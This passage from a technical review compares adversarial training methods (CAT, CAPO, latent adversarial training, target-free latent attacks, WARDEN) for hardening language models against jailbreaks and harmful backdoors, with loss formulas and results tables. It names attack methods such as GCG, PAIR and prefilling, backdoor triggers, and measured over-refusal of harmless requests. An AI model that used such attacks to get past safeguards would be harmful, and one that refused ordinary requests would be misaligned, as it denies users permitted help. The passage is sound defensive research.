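training: min_θ [ −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u) ]

The first training term moves the model towards the refusal, and the second moves it away from the harmful reply. The third uses ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u) to keep the model from refusing everything. Since the second term can fall without limit, Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs to the first two terms.

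The second method, CAPO, uses the same attack but needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model with the original model p_0, which sees the unperturbed request:

h = log[ p(y | x + δ) / p_0(y | x) ] − log[ p(ŷ | x + δ) / p_0(ŷ | x) ]

The update minimises (h − 1/(2β))², which moves h towards 1/(2β). The paper prints a minus sign before the square, presumably a misprint, since it would push h away from that target. Because the target is finite, making the refusal ever more probable does not keep lowering the loss.

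Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of an attack's success rate. Training on perturbed embeddings also protected the models against attacks made of real text. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO resisted GCG and two other automated attacks on every request. One of these, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT and on 40% against a published R2D2 model. However, the R2D2 model started from a different version of the network, so the two models differ in more than the attack used in training.

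CAT and CAPO need 20 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Over a full training run, R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes, according to Xhonneux and colleagues.

They also found that R2D2 had partly trained its model to refuse requests because of their phrasing. The model declined "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". Standard multiple-choice benchmarks did not reveal this because they do not use the chat format in which the model refuses. On 40 harmless commands in that format, the CAT model refused far fewer than the R2D2 model.

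### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds a perturbation δ to the activations inside the network. If f is the part of the model before the attacked layer and g the part after it, the perturbed model computes g(f(x) + δ) for an input x. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version, in which the perturbation raises the loss on examples of desired behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues introduced a targeted version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). They argue that hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so attacks there may reach the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour.

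For refusal training, their attack both raises the harmful reply and lowers the refusal:

attack: min_δ [ −log p(ŷ | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − p(y | f(x) + δ)) ]

training: min_θ [ −log p(y | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − p(ŷ | f(x) + δ)) + benign loss ]

The benign loss is either the cross-entropy on ordinary conversations or the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on them. The attack changes only the activations at the request's tokens, usually in four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit.

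The attack's second term largely avoids the waste in the earlier example. Its slope with respect to log p(y) is p(y)/(1 − p(y)), which is 9 when the refusal has a probability of 0.9 but only 0.01 when that probability is 0.01. Once the refusal is unlikely, the attack works almost entirely on making the harmful reply more likely.

Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat three times with each method. The table shows success rates averaged over six tests, ranging from direct requests to automated jailbreaks. Compute is the number of forward and backward passes relative to refusal training without attacks.

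| Training | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU (general knowledge) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 97.6% | 46.4% | – |
| Refusal training | 11.2% | 93.6% | 45.6% | 1 |
| R2D2 | 2.9% | 93.8% | 44.1% | 6,558 |
| Embedding attacks | 1.7% | 94.4% | 44.8% | 9 |
| Embedding attacks and targeted LAT | 1.1% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 9 |

Most of the improvement comes before the hidden-layer attacks are added. They lower the average by only about half a point, and on several tests the difference is within the standard error. Sheshadri and colleagues also estimate that, in some cases, most of the successes the automatic grader counts are false.

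LAT had a larger effect on backdoors that make a model behave harmfully. Here the training loss is log(1 + e^(−h)), where h is β times the model's preference for the harmless reply over the harmful one, relative to the original model. The attack maximises −log(1 + e^h). Mianjy and Arora's reflected loss uses the same pair of functions, so an exact attack would also maximise the training loss.

Across five backdoored models, the average reward with the trigger present was −6.3 after ordinary preference training and 1.9 after latent adversarial training (LAT). The training did not use the triggers. Without a trigger, the average reward was slightly lower with LAT, at 3.9 compared with 4.0.

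### Targeted and untargeted attacks compared

Ablations that change only the attack objective are rare for language models. Sheshadri and colleagues report one on Llama-3-8B-instruct, where the untargeted attack's only objective is to prevent the refusal. The first five rows give attack success rates.

| Test | No further training | Refusal training | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
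| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 37.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 7.6% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 63.6% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Training on targeted attacks gave the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate on all five tests. On two of them, training on untargeted attacks gave a higher rate than refusal training without attacks. One of these was prefilling, which starts the model's reply with compliant words to test whether it recovers, and there the rate was 24 points higher. Training on targeted attacks lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.6 points relative to refusal training, while training on untargeted attacks barely lowered it.

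A plausible explanation is that the untargeted objective only requires the attack to prevent the given refusal. An attack can do this without making a harmful reply more likely, so the update may mainly teach the model to restore the refusal's opening words, which prefilling bypasses. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) raises a similar concern about training on fixed refusals, because a model that always opens with one looks safe even if it cannot correct its own unsafe continuation.

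The comparison covers only one model, with three training runs per method. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the perturbation limits by a search in each experiment, so the two attacks may also have differed in strength. The comparison also does not show whether the combined attack is better than one that only makes the harmful reply more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed testing an attack that makes the refusal less likely, or separate attacks for the two training terms, but left both to future work.

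*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) implements LAT with the plain difference log p(ŷ) − log p(y) as both the attack loss and the training loss. The attack takes 16 steps within an ℓ2 radius of 6. The paper compares LAT with other defences but does not test other attack losses, so it does not show how the choice of attack loss affects robustness.

### Changing only the strength

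Xhonneux and colleagues varied the attack's strength in CAPO on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Fine-tuning with the same loss but no attack did not improve robustness. A single attack step as long as the full perturbation radius worked about as well as ten steps, although the model lost slightly more general ability. They do not report the sudden collapse that one-step training can cause in image classifiers, but one small model is too little evidence to rule it out.

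Larger radii made the model more robust and less capable. At the extremes, one model was robust but no longer useful, and others were less robust than the original. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) derives a bound on the robust error that falls as the embedding radius grows, which is consistent with the gain in robustness. The proof applies to simplified linear transformers, not full language models.

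Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high gives with only four data points, so the result offers limited support for using embedding attacks, which take less compute, to predict robustness to text attacks.

### Large shifts with no target reply

A targeted attack always needs a harmful reply to aim for, and a narrow set of replies may teach a narrow defence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, use an attack loss that contains no reply at all. The attack learns K unit vectors v_1, …, v_K and adds each one, multiplied by a fixed strength λ, to the activations of an early layer. For each vector, it measures the average change c_k in a later layer over a batch of harmful requests and maximises

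‖C‖_* = the sum of the singular values of C = [c_1, …, c_K]

This sum, the nuclear norm, grows when the changes are large and when they point in different directions. Two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular and 1.41 if they are identical. Because c_k is an average, a vector scores well only if it shifts most requests in a similar way. The model then learns to refuse under all K perturbations, while a KL term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

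Like a loss that only lowers the probability of a refusal, this loss does not require the new behaviour to be harmful. The perturbations still produced more harmful replies as the search went on. One likely reason is that the model normally refuses these requests, so a large change that is consistent across requests moves it away from refusing altogether, not just from one wording of the refusal.

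Chen and colleagues compare the method with targeted LAT and three other defences. ReFAT removes a "refusal direction" computed from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and Deep-Refusal removes such directions at random layers and token positions. DAT (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*) combines embedding attacks with varied prompts generated by a diffusion language model. In each cell, the first number is the average harmfulness score over seven attacks, and the second is the percentage of harmless but sensitive-looking requests that the model refuses. Lower is better for both.

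| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 / 5.6 | 15.7 / 10.0 | 50.8 / 1.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 / 21.5 | 6.6 / 38.4 | 12.7 / 4.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 / 16.7 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 12.1 / 3.6 |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0 / 18.1 | 6.7 / 32.3 | 11.9 / 3.9 |
| DAT | 8.7 / 15.4 | 6.3 / 27.4 | 10.9 / 3.3 |
| Target-free | 4.1 / 12.5 | 4.2 / 19.5 | 5.3 / 4.2 |

The target-free attack gives the most robust model in every column. On Llama-3-8B, about two thirds of its lead over targeted LAT comes from a single code-based test. All the defences increase needless refusals, by a factor of about two or more on Llama-3-8B. Targeted LAT looks much worse here than in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, where it hardly affected answers to harmless requests. This is probably in part because the test here uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

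In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues varied only the attack, comparing no attack, one targeted direction, the 64 most dissimilar of 512 target-free directions, and all 512. The targeted direction did better than no attack, and both target-free sets did considerably better than the targeted direction. Since 64 directions worked as well as 512, they conclude that the variety of the attacks matters, not their number.

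The experiment does not fully establish this, because the targeted version used one direction per round, so the objective and the number of directions changed together. Training on 64 similar directions would show whether the variety of directions matters rather than their number. Training on 64 targeted attacks with different harmful replies would show whether dropping the target helps at all. One of the two robustness measures also uses the 512 perturbations, which favours models trained on them.

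### Changing the data, the target or the weights

Most other successors keep a targeted attack and change other parts of the method. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with changes to the text, so the attack searches a larger set of inputs for one that produces the same harmful reply. *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues) extends targeted LAT to requests in several languages. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed for both the attack and the update.

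*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) changes the attack's target to responses that conflict with a desired personality trait. It trains on 66 statements about personality traits, whereas earlier work on latent adversarial training (LAT) used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses a similar target, with perturbations that push the model to agree with undesirable statements.

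WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), is a useful control because it leaves the attack procedure unchanged. It changes only how the update combines the losses of different examples, weighting each in proportion to e^(L/τ), where L is the example's loss and τ sets how strongly the weights differ. At τ = 1, an example with a loss of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 1.

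On Mistral-7B, this lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT. On Llama-3-8B, one version lowered CAT's rate from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. These tests also used 40 harmful requests, and Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tuned the weighting for each model. Even so, the gains on Mistral-7B are large enough that comparing two attack losses could easily mislead if the training losses also differ.
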